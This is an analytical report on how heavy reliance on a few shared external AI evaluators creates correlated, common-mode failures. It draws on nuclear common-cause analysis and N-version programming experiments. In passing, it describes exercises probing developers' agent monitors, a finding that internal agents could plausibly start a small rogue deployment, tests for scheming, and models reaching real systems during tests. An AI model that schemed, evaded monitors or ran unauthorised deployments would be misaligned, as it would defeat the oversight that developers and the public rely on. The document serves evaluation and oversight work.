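# Common-mode failures when many AI developers rely on the same few external evaluators

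## Who tests frontier models from outside, and how concentrated the work is

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta test each new model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour before release, and ask private firms, nonprofits or government institutes to do part of that testing. They use these external evaluators to fill gaps in their own expertise and to assure the public that the developer is not the only one judging its models.

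A small group of evaluators does most of the outside testing, and the same ones work for rival developers. This creates a risk of what engineers call common-mode failure, in which one shared cause makes several parties fail together. In 2026, misconfigured tests at one evaluator, the security firm Irregular, let models from all four developers named above reach real computer systems. How far one evaluator's mistake can spread depends on how many developers the evaluator serves and whether anyone else checks the same thing.

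### What an external evaluation consists of

An evaluation begins with a question about a model, such as whether it could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. The evaluator turns the question into tasks or scenarios for the model. For anything beyond written questions and answers, it also builds an evaluation environment: the computers, network and simulated targets in which the model will act. Software called the harness gives the model its instructions, runs the commands the model writes, feeds back the output and records everything. Scoring turns that record into a number or a verdict. A script can check tasks that have one right answer, while others need a human or a second AI model as judge. Finally, people interpret the result by deciding what a score of, say, 60% implies about danger in the real world.

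Tests of hacking skill are often capture-the-flag exercises, in which the evaluator hides a short secret text (the "flag") on a deliberately vulnerable computer. The model has to break in and find the flag, and submitting it counts as proof that the break-in worked.

Any of these parts can contain a setup error, a mistake that has nothing to do with the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of frontier developers, lists problems that can turn up when a second team repeats a test: faulty implementation, strong sensitivity to small changes in the prompt, biased scoring, and effects of settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Evaluators can also misinterpret results. The same report recommends that reviewers ask whether a capture-the-flag exercise measures real offensive ability or only skill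 at puzzles.

Evaluators often test a model with its safeguards off. A released model refuses many harmful requests, and its refusals reveal little about what it could do for someone who got around them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving cybersecurity and biology testers versions with and without safety mitigations to measure the underlying capability. For some work OpenAI supplies a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, even a harmful one. Testing without safeguards measures capability better, but if the model won't refuse to attack a target, only the isolation of the test environment keeps the attack from reaching outside systems.

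Some outside assessors review a developer's tests instead of running their own. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned it for harmful uses to estimate the worst a malicious actor could achieve. It then asked outside assessors to review the method and results, because few organisations beyond the major developers have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment. OpenAI changed the procedure in response to their comments. But as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, a review of methods cannot catch implementation errors that appear only when somebody runs the test. So when a developer reports that an outside organisation examined a result, the result may still have been measured only once.

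### The evaluators and their clients

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for stricter outside audits of AI companies, describes a field with few specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. It also lists a few government agencies, including the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Most of the private evaluators specialise. Irregular tests hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit, is best known for measuring a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. SecureBio tests knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and its Virology Capabilities Test was part of the outside testing of OpenAI's GPT-5. Gray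 Swan, another security firm, measures how easily attackers can get a model to break its rules or hijack it through text that it reads. Anthropic and OpenAI both used Gray Swan's tests in 2025.

The government institutes cover several risk areas. UK AISI and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and both institutes kept working with the two companies in 2025. They can also test a model without an invitation if its developer publishes the weights, as CAISI did with the Chinese developer DeepSeek. *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* classes that evaluation, and the capability tests of METR and UK AISI, as work that makes developers easy to compare. Comparing developers easily usually means giving every model the same test, so a flaw in that test affects every result.

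New evaluators have joined since the autumn of 2026. Anthropic partnered with the consultancy Accenture to set up a full-service evaluation practice, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). OpenAI's November list of "embedded assessors", outside staff who work within the company, includes the nonprofit Transluce and Goodfire, a firm that studies the internal workings of models.

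The table sets these evaluators against the four developers. The years mark work on record, and some of the relationships go back further.

| Evaluator | Main subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Autonomy, misalignment, monitoring | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Irregular | Cybersecurity | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Apollo Research | Scheming | 2025 | 2026 | 2025 | |
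| SecureBio | Biology | 2026 | 2025 | | |
| Gray Swan | Attacks on safeguards | 2025 | 2025 | | |
| UK AISI | Several areas | 2025 | 2025 | 2025 | |
| CAISI | Several areas | 2025 | 2025 | | |
| Accenture | General evaluation practice | 2026 | | | |
| Transluce | Quality of alignment tests | | 2026 | | |
| Goodfire | Model internals | | 2026 | | |

An empty cell does not prove that no work took place, since even the terms of the agreement are confidential under the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published. The filled cells also represent different amounts of work. METR had access at Google and Meta for one joint report, but has had several separate assignments at Anthropic and OpenAI. Still, only two of the ten evaluators in the table have worked with all four developers, and one of those two evaluators is the only private firm listed that specialises in testing hacking ability.

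### METR's assignments

METR has a more varied set of roles than any other evaluator. Its list of its 2026 work starts in March with a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. That month METR also published the results of an exercise in which a staff member spent three weeks trying to get past the software that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. In October it published a similar three-week exercise against OpenAI's monitoring, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, another safety research group. METR also agreed to investigate the 2026 incidents in which Anthropic's models reached real systems during tests.

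The widest of these projects was the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the nonprofit had access for this project to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to nonpublic information on how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

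Here one team's judgement covers four companies. Part of the reassurance rests on METR's finding that the best models had to reason in ordinary language on hard tasks, which lets monitors read the reasoning. METR supported that finding with details of the models' architecture, statements from the companies, and tests of how models performed on four benchmarks when they could not reason first. The other evidence might have exposed a misleading benchmark result, but if METR had misread the evidence as a whole, the mistake would have affected its conclusions about all four companies. The project's breadth also had a benefit, since METR credits it for a firmer statement about risk than its earlier work had allowed.

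METR's relationship with Anthropic became closer in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators, and mentioned early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions.

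*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, freely gives METR's main conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying it could help competitors. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and which findings depended on them. Outside readers can see what METR concluded but cannot check much of the reasoning, and a second evaluator without the same access would have trouble finding a mistake in it.

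OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's text, as reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and expects to test the monitoring system again. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly subvert their developers' intentions and whether safeguards would detect it. Goodfire will analyse model internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which its staff will review how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception. The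 subjects overlap somewhat, since METR and Apollo are both looking for models that misbehave and for failures to notice it. But the division of labour matters more than the number of evaluators, because the plan does not have two of them answer the same question with separate methods and compare the results. If Transluce made a mistake in its review of the alignment tests, for instance, OpenAI itself would probably have to find it.

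METR's position also means it holds several companies' secrets. Its 2026 list includes two security incidents. Attackers stole a key for access to public models and later probed METR's publicly reachable systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

### How to measure the concentration

The broadest count of outside testing so far is *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It covers 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its safety tests at release, and traces each evaluation cited there to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal to the developers. That leaves about 166 external evaluations, or a little over two per system card. The study describes the visible external testing as thin and finds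 that the same evaluators recur across developers, and that developers in some cases fund the evaluators that test their models.

The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it misses confidential tests. A tally of citations also gives a brief check the same weight as a month of work. The finding that concentration is significantly greater than chance allocation would produce applies to the sources of funding, not to each evaluator's share of the testing.

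For shares of testing, competition economics has a suitable measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Write each evaluator's share of the work as a fraction of one, square the shares and add them up:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If one evaluator does all the work, H is 1. If four evaluators share it equally, H is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. Uneven shares raise H. If one of the four does 70% of the work and the others do 10% each, H is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52. The inverse, 1/H, is the number of equal-sized evaluators that would produce the same H, so the work in this uneven case is about as concentrated as if two evaluators shared it equally. For comparison, the 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market with H above 0.18 as highly concentrated (written as 1,800 because they use percentages).

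The result depends heavily on how broadly one defines the field. Suppose eight evaluators each do an eighth of all external testing. The index for the whole field is 8 × 0.125² = 0.125, which looks fairly low. But if two of them test only cyber risks, two only biology, two only autonomy and two only scheming, a developer that needs a cyber test can choose between only two organisations, and the index in every area is 0.5. In general, if evaluators never work outside their own area and there are *k* areas of equal size, the pooled index equals the average index of the areas divided by *k*. Pooling the four areas here therefore understates concentration by a factor of four. If one of the two cyber testers does 90% of the cyber work, the index for that area rises to 0.82.

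The real field is less tidy than this, because METR and the government institutes work in more than one area. But *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a similar specialisation, and an expert in virology cannot check a misconfigured network. The index for each risk area is therefore the relevant measure for shared failures. Nobody can calculate it reliably from system cards while so much of the work stays confidential.

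Even a good index for each area should be accompanied by the number of developers each evaluator serves and the number of evaluators that independently test the same thing for each developer. If four evaluators have equal shares of the cyber work for four developers, the index is 0.25 whether each developer has its own evaluator or every developer uses all four. In the first case, an evaluator's mistake affects only one developer, but no other evaluator is there to notice it. In the second, the mistake affects all four developers, but the other three evaluators have tested the same models and might notice that the results disagree.

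### Shared funding and shared people

Separate organisations may also depend on the same funders. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that money for outside evaluation comes mainly from the same few philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Shared funding can influence which risks several evaluators study, though it does not cause technical faults such as a failed scoring script. If one funder changed its mind, several evaluators could also shrink in the same year. The sums have become large, with METR raising commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

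The evaluators also have people in common. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examined the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, and found recurring names. One METR board member, formerly its chief operating officer, was earlier a founding adviser at Transluce. Bak-Coleman argues that many of the members belong to one network, which grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement strongly interested in catastrophic risks. He is a hostile critic who dismisses claims that AI could destroy humanity as crank claims. A shared adviser is also weak evidence that two organisations make the same technical mistakes, though it is better evidence that they might share assumptions about what deserves testing.

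Evaluators also have commercial ties to developers and to each other. The research group Epoch AI says it has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and developed a mathematics benchmark for OpenAI, and it also built a software engineering benchmark for METR. A developer that consults both METR and Epoch may therefore get less independent evidence than it would from two unconnected evaluators.

### Why so few organisations do this work

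The skills needed to evaluate frontier models are scarce. Evaluating biological risk well requires understanding both laboratory biology and how a language model's test results can mislead, and the Frontier Model Forum found in 2025 that few outside organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Test materials are also getting more expensive. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that a client had asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder cybersecurity benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the company's chief executive said he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Larger tests also use more computing power, which a small newcomer has to pay for or persuade a developer to provide.

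Confidentiality further limits the number of evaluators. An evaluator may need an unreleased model, a version without safeguards or a record of the model's reasoning, all of which a developer has good reason to guard. OpenAI requires nondisclosure agreements and strict security for sensitive access, and it reviews publications before they appear. Each additional evaluator increases the risk that a model or trade secret will leak, so it makes sense for a developer to return to an organisation it already trusts.

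Short testing periods can also favor established evaluators. Some testers told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks with a model before release, and rate limits can slow them further. Until recently, outsiders often received only the final version, shortly before the public did, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). An established evaluator can run its existing harness on a new model immediately, while a newcomer that still has to build its environment may have nothing to report by launch day. Tight deadlines also leave less time to check the setup.

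Access for testing before release is largely voluntary, and developers decide whom to invite, when, and for what. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side". *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* also argues that independent evaluation depends on the goodwill of a small group of companies. Embedding evaluators inside a company has not removed that dependence. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part in its pilot and decides on any request for more access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an evaluator said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

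People in the field have long disagreed about which of these constraints matters most. Developers have tended to point to a shortage of qualified evaluators, and evaluators to a shortage of access. Events in autumn 2026 give the evaluators' view some support. Within about two months of public promises by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI in September, METR had staff inside one company and an agreement with the other, and Transluce, Apollo and Goodfire had new assignments. The supply of experts cannot have changed much in that time, but the developers' willingness to grant access plainly had. Much of the new access, however, went to organisations that already had some. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for each company to embed several evaluation organisations across a range of risk areas and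 to let them publish where their conclusions differ. Because only a handful of organisations are qualified, every developer could easily end up with the same ones.

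## What a common-mode failure is, and how to calculate its effect

Engineers who design reactors or aircraft seldom rely on a single part to prevent an accident. They add a second pump or a third computer and count on at least one working. If each of two pumps fails to start once in 100 attempts and the failures are unrelated, both will fail only once in 10,000 attempts. In a common-mode failure, a single cause stops both pumps, so the chance of losing both is higher than 1 in 10,000.

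The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) uses the equivalent term "common cause failure", which it defines as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". Most nuclear risk assessments completed around that time found that such failures contributed significantly to the estimated frequency of core damage.

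In one of the guide's examples, a pump stops because of moisture in its control cabinet. A steam leak had made the room humid, and maintenance staff had not sealed the cabinet properly. A second pump would fail for the same reason only if its cabinet was also unsealed and stood in the same humid air. Analysts therefore look for causes and for coupling factors, which expose several components to the same cause. Similar designs, locations and maintenance procedures are examples. For external evaluators, a coupling factor might be a network template that staff copy from one client's test to the next, or a scoring script that two organisations downloaded from the same place.

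The failures don't have to happen at the same time. Standby equipment can sit broken for weeks before anyone needs it, so the IAEA guide's criterion is whether the failures fell between two opportunities to discover them. By that standard, a misconfigured network that affects one developer's test in March and another's in June causes a single common-mode failure if nobody checked the network in between.

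### Coincidence, cascade and conflict of interest

In a common-mode failure, removing one cause would have prevented all the failures. If two evaluators make unrelated mistakes in the same month, that is a coincidence, because fixing one mistake would have done nothing about the other. Investigators often can't tell at first whether failures share a cause, and the IAEA guide advises them to treat failures that occur close together in time as potentially related until they have looked.

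In a cascade, one failure causes the next. For example, a model might escape from one evaluator's test environment and damage a second evaluator's systems. The guide does not count cascades as common-cause failures. It also excludes known dependencies, such as a shared power supply, mainly because analysts put those directly into their model of the plant and do not want to count them twice. A shared evaluator is also a known dependency, so a strict nuclear analyst might classify it separately, but the arithmetic is the same either way.

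A conflict of interest, such as depending on a developer's money or goodwill, gives an evaluator a motive to soften its conclusions, and any resulting errors will tend to favour the developer. A setup error can go in either direction, and even an honest evaluator can make one. Changing who pays the evaluator won't fix a misconfigured network. The two problems can overlap, though. If every evaluator feared losing access to the same developer, that fear would be a shared cause of lenient findings.

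### Two ways to share a failure

A *shared evaluator* is one organisation that many developers rely on, so its mistake affects all of them. The 2026 incidents at Irregular had this structure.

In *false redundancy*, several evaluators check the same model, but their checks share a component, method or assumption, so one flaw can defeat them all. Suppose two evaluators separately run the same benchmark, whose answer key is wrong. They will report similar scores, and the developer will probably take the agreement as confirmation.

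For a shared evaluator, we want to know how many developers a mistake will affect, whereas for false redundancy we want to know how likely it is that every check on a model misses the same danger. A field can have both problems at once, for example if all developers use the same three evaluators and all three evaluators use the same harness.

### One error source for five developers

Suppose five developers each undergo one test campaign in a round of testing, and each campaign has a 2% chance of a serious setup error. The 2% is illustrative, not an estimate of the real rate.

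If each developer has its own evaluator and the errors are independent, the chance that none of the five is hit is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the chance that at least one is hit is 9.6%. The chance that all five are hit is 0.02⁵, about 3 in a billion. If all five campaigns instead depend on one error source, such as a network template that a single evaluator reuses, either all five developers are hit or none is. The chance that at least one is hit and the chance that all five are hit are then both 2%.

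The expected number of developers affected per round is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1, whether the five share one evaluator or each use a different one. With a shared evaluator, incidents happen about a fifth as often, but each one affects all five developers.

Whether that is worse depends on how harm adds up. If each affected developer suffers the same loss regardless of what happens to the others, the average loss is the same with shared or separate evaluators. If most of the harm comes from having any incident at all, because one investigation and one repair fix it for every developer, sharing is better. Sharing is worse if harm grows faster than the number of developers affected, which seems plausible for mistakes that hide a danger. One developer's underestimate of its model's hacking ability may stand out against its competitors' results, but five developers that make the same mistake may all relax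 their safeguards in the same year.

If harm grows with the square of the number of developers affected, one affected developer counts as 1 and five count as 25. The expected harm per round is then 0.108 with independent evaluators and 25 × 0.02 = 0.5 with a shared one, which is more than four times as much. A shared evaluator could make up for this by being more careful, and with five clients it might have the budget to do so. But it would need to cut its error rate from 2% to about 0.4% to match the independent evaluators.

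Sharing a source of error is also worse when recovery requires an unaffected evaluator. After a setup error, somebody has to repeat the tests, and an evaluator whose test environment works could do that or supply results for comparison. The chance that no such evaluator is left is 2% if all five share one source of error, compared with the 3 in a billion calculated above if they are independent.

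Rare failures also give less warning. Over twenty rounds, five independent evaluators have only a 13% chance of making no serious errors, so the field would probably see a small incident and learn from it. A single shared source has a 67% chance of a clean record over the same period. Developers could easily read that record as proof of a good evaluator, although the source's error rate is the same as each independent evaluator's.

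### Partly shared causes: the beta-factor model

Most real arrangements lie somewhere between complete independence and a single error source. Nuclear analysts often describe them with the beta-factor model, which splits each component's failure probability *p* into two parts. A fraction β of it comes from shared causes that disable every component together. The remaining fraction, 1 − β, comes from causes that strike one component at a time. The chance that all *n* components fail is then approximately

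P(all fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

With five developers, p = 0.02 and β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, and the independent part is 0.018⁵, or about 2 in a billion. The total is about 0.2%, which makes five simultaneous failures about 600,000 times as likely as they would be if all errors were independent. Nearly all of the total comes from the shared part, so reducing each evaluator's independent error rate would barely change it. Even with β = 0.01, the chance would be 0.02%.

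| Share of failures from common causes (β) | At least one developer hit | All five hit | Expected harm if it grows with the square of the number hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 0.0000003% | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 5.9% | 1% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 0.50 |

In nuclear safety, the IAEA guide gives 0.1 as a presumably conservative value for a first screening, in which analysts decide which groups of pumps, valves or generators need detailed study. There is no particular reason why it should fit AI evaluators. It also seems wrong to assign a single β to an organisation. If an evaluator puts every client's test on the same standard network, β could be close to 1 for network errors but near zero for mistakes in a task that its staff wrote for one client.

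The model is also crude because a shared cause must affect either every developer or none. An error in a cyber environment would not affect a developer that had ordered only biology tests. The alpha-factor model, which the IAEA guide recommends, can represent causes that affect only some developers. For each *k*, analysts estimate αₖ, the share of all failure events that involve exactly *k* components. If evaluators had recorded 20 setup errors, of which 15 affected one developer, 4 affected two and 1 affected all five, the estimates would be α₁ = 0.75, α₂ = 0.2 and α₅ = 0.05.

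Nobody has good data for estimating either β or the alphas for evaluators. Even nuclear plants have this problem, because multiple failures are so rare that a single plant almost never accumulates enough of them. Analysts therefore pool events from many plants and judge whether each one could have happened at the plant they are studying. Outside testing of AI models has a much shorter record. Being 99% confident that an evaluator's rate of serious setup errors is no more than 2% would take about 228 campaigns in a row without one.

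### Two evaluators for one model

Now take one model and two evaluators, each of which misses a certain kind of danger 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, both will miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If their misses are correlated, the chance is higher:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here *p* is each evaluator's chance of missing the danger and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if the evaluators are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. The formula is a special case of one in *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of research on backup software, where the chance that two programs both fail is the product of their separate failure probabilities plus the covariance, which measures how far the failures tend to coincide.

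With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both evaluators miss the danger is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%. That is lower than the 20% chance for one evaluator, but three times the 4% chance for two independent evaluators. If the first evaluator misses the danger, the second has a 60% chance of missing it too.

A second clean result is less reassuring when evaluators tend to miss the same things. Suppose there is a 10% chance before testing that a model has the danger being tested for, and that the evaluators never raise false alarms. One clean result lowers the probability to 2.2%. A second lowers it to 0.4% if the evaluators' misses are independent, but only to 1.3% if their misses correlate at 0.5.

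A related formula converts a number of correlated evaluators into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If *n* evaluators each estimate the same quantity, such as a model's success rate on a class of attacks, averaging their estimates cancels some of the random error but not the error they share. If their errors have equal variance and every pair has correlation ρ, the average is as precise as one from *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent evaluators. With a correlation of 0.5, two evaluators are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones and five to 1.67. However many the developer hires, the effective number stays below 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case. With a correlation of 0.1, ten evaluators are equivalent to about 5.3. The formula applies to averages of estimates. It is less useful for calculating the chance that every evaluator misses a danger, because that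 chance depends on where the correlation comes from.

### Why separate teams fail on the same cases

Evaluators' misses can be correlated even if the evaluators share no code, staff or data. The clearest account of this comes from N-version programming, a technique in which several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Computer scientists proposed it in the 1970s, but its cost confined it mostly to safety-critical systems. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes people experimenting with multiple versions again now that language models can write code cheaply.

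Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, asked what it would take for separately written programs to fail independently. For each input *x*, they defined a function θ(x), the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on that input. Later writers call it the difficulty of the input. Suppose two teams work in complete isolation. On any given input, their chances of failing are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows in advance which input will come up, and averaging over all the inputs gives

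P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E stands for the average over inputs and Var for the variance, a measure of how much difficulty varies. The first term is the answer under independence. The variance cannot be negative, so isolated teams fail together at least as often as independence would imply, and more often unless every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee considered equal difficulty unlikely in most applications.

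The same thing happens with evaluators. Suppose that a third of all dangers are hard to detect and each evaluator misses 60% of those, while nobody misses the rest. Each evaluator then misses 20% of dangers overall. Two evaluators working independently will both miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the hard third, which is 12% of all dangers. A correlation of 0.5 gives the same figure, even though these evaluators share no component. One evaluator's miss is a sign that the danger was hard to detect, so the other has probably missed it too.

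The effect is larger when failures are rare. Littlewood and colleagues give an artificial example in which every version succeeds on 99% of inputs and difficulty varies among the remaining 1%. A single randomly chosen version fails with probability 0.0058. Two versions fail together with probability 0.0037, compared with 0.0000336 if their failures were independent. Adding the second version removes only about a third of the failures, and an engineer who assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of 110.

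Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many versions a designer would need. In one of their examples, the average version fails twice in 10,000 runs and the designer wants a majority vote that fails less than once in a billion runs. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but with a modest spread of difficulty, it takes seventeen.

When more than half of all versions would fail on an input, adding voters to a majority vote also makes the wrong answer more likely to win. In the example, each evaluator misses 60% of the hard dangers, so a majority vote among three evaluators misses 65% of them. That is 21.6% of all dangers, slightly more than the 20% a single evaluator misses. If a developer instead acts whenever any of the three raises an alarm, the overall miss rate drops to 7.2%. That rule causes more false alarms, which the example leaves out, but majority voting seems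 hard to justify for dangers that most evaluators would miss.

Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture all of this, and a comparison supports their doubt. Take five evaluators who each miss 20% of dangers, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two. If the correlation comes from hard cases, as above, all five miss 0.6⁵ of the hard third, or 2.6% of all dangers. Suppose instead that it comes from a shared component, which fully determines all five verdicts in half of all cases, while the evaluators judge independently in the other half. All five then miss 10%. Although the correlation is the same, adding evaluators of the same quality would eventually catch almost all the hard cases in the first example, but could not bring the miss rate below 10% in the second while they all kept the shared component.

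### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known test of whether real programmers fail together appeared in 1986. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students each write a version of the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile. All the students worked from one specification, which the experimenters had improved after difficulties in an earlier study, and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

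Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Each was given a different set, because a single shared set would have filtered out the common faults that the experimenters were looking for. They then ran every program on a million more inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests. Any discrepancy counted as a failure.

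The individual versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, as many as eight failed. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect joint failures on about 126 inputs. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, which is too large to attribute plausibly to chance.

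By a rough calculation from the published counts, the average pair of versions failed together on about 13 of the million inputs, compared with 0.4 expected if failures were independent. If all the versions are treated as equally reliable, that corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.02. When individual failures are this rare, p² is so small that even a slight correlation adds far more joint failures than p² predicts.

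In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved versions from both universities, 3,000 miles apart, so the faults did not come from students copying each other. Several students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them. More than one remembered that an angle of zero means a straight line but forgot that 180 degrees does too. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, the first did as well. The student with the most experience of real-time programming also made several of the common mistakes. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for any of these faults, and suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others for everyone.

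Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had measured the casual habits of classroom programmers, that the problem was too small and the testing inadequate, and that a disciplined process would have eliminated most of the faults. In their own study, six teams had written a flight control program in six languages, and the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

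In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their critics had counted the wrong thing, because a voting system breaks down when versions fail on the same input, whether or not their faults are identical. In the 1986 experiment, seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of two programs had often caused joint failures. The UCLA group had reported neither failure rates nor a test of independence, and its specification had prescribed many of the algorithms and intermediate results, which left the teams less room to differ. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had also reproduced the Knight and Leveson result in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, rejecting independence for 20 versions collected from four universities.

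The reply is obviously partisan, but it seems to settle the narrow question of independence, since the critics had no contrary measurement. Their other claim, that better development methods would reduce joint failures, remained open because nobody had run a controlled comparison. Extra versions did help in the experiment. The average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for single versions to 0.00004 for majority votes among three. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about 0.000001, so the improvement was far smaller than the theory predicted. Littlewood and colleagues add that these are averages, and that some three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

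This result may not carry over directly to AI evaluation, because evaluators deciding what to test in a new model have more freedom to differ than programmers writing a short program to a precise specification. But Knight and Leveson used a reference program to detect when every version in a group was wrong, and evaluators rarely have anything like it. They can notice when they disagree, but if they all miss the same danger, their reports will agree and won't reveal the mistake.

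Measuring how much failures depend on each other is at least more practical for evaluators than for aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability life-critical systems require, because joint failures should be too rare to observe. If evaluators miss something like a fifth of dangers, a few hundred cases with known answers would be enough for a useful estimate.

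### Deliberately different methods

If isolated teams stumble over the same hard cases, one response is to make them work differently. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in this direction in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Instead of one difficulty function for everybody, each method of development has its own, θ_A for method A and θ_B for method B. The chance that a program from each method fails on the same input is

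P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance replaces the variance in the earlier formula. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, which happens when the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. In principle, two different methods can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the example of the hard dangers, the joint miss rate depends on how far the hard dangers overlap. Suppose each of two methods has its own hard third, and an evaluator misses 60% of the dangers that are hard for its method and none of the others, so that it misses 20% overall. If the same dangers are hard for both methods, two evaluators using different methods together miss 12%, as before. If half of each method's hard dangers are also hard for the other, they miss 6%. An overlap of one third gives 4%, the same as independence,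 and with no overlap they miss nothing. A test in which a model attempts attacks and an examination of the model's internals might well have different hard thirds, while two attack exercises from separate organisations probably have nearly the same hard third.

It is unclear how often the covariance is negative in practice. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive value from the 1986 data, treating different groups of programs as the products of different methods. They found a negative value in another experiment, but under rather contrived conditions. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They make the weaker, more easily accepted claim that two methods are unlikely to have exactly the same difficulty function, so using both should beat using either one twice when the methods are equally good on average.

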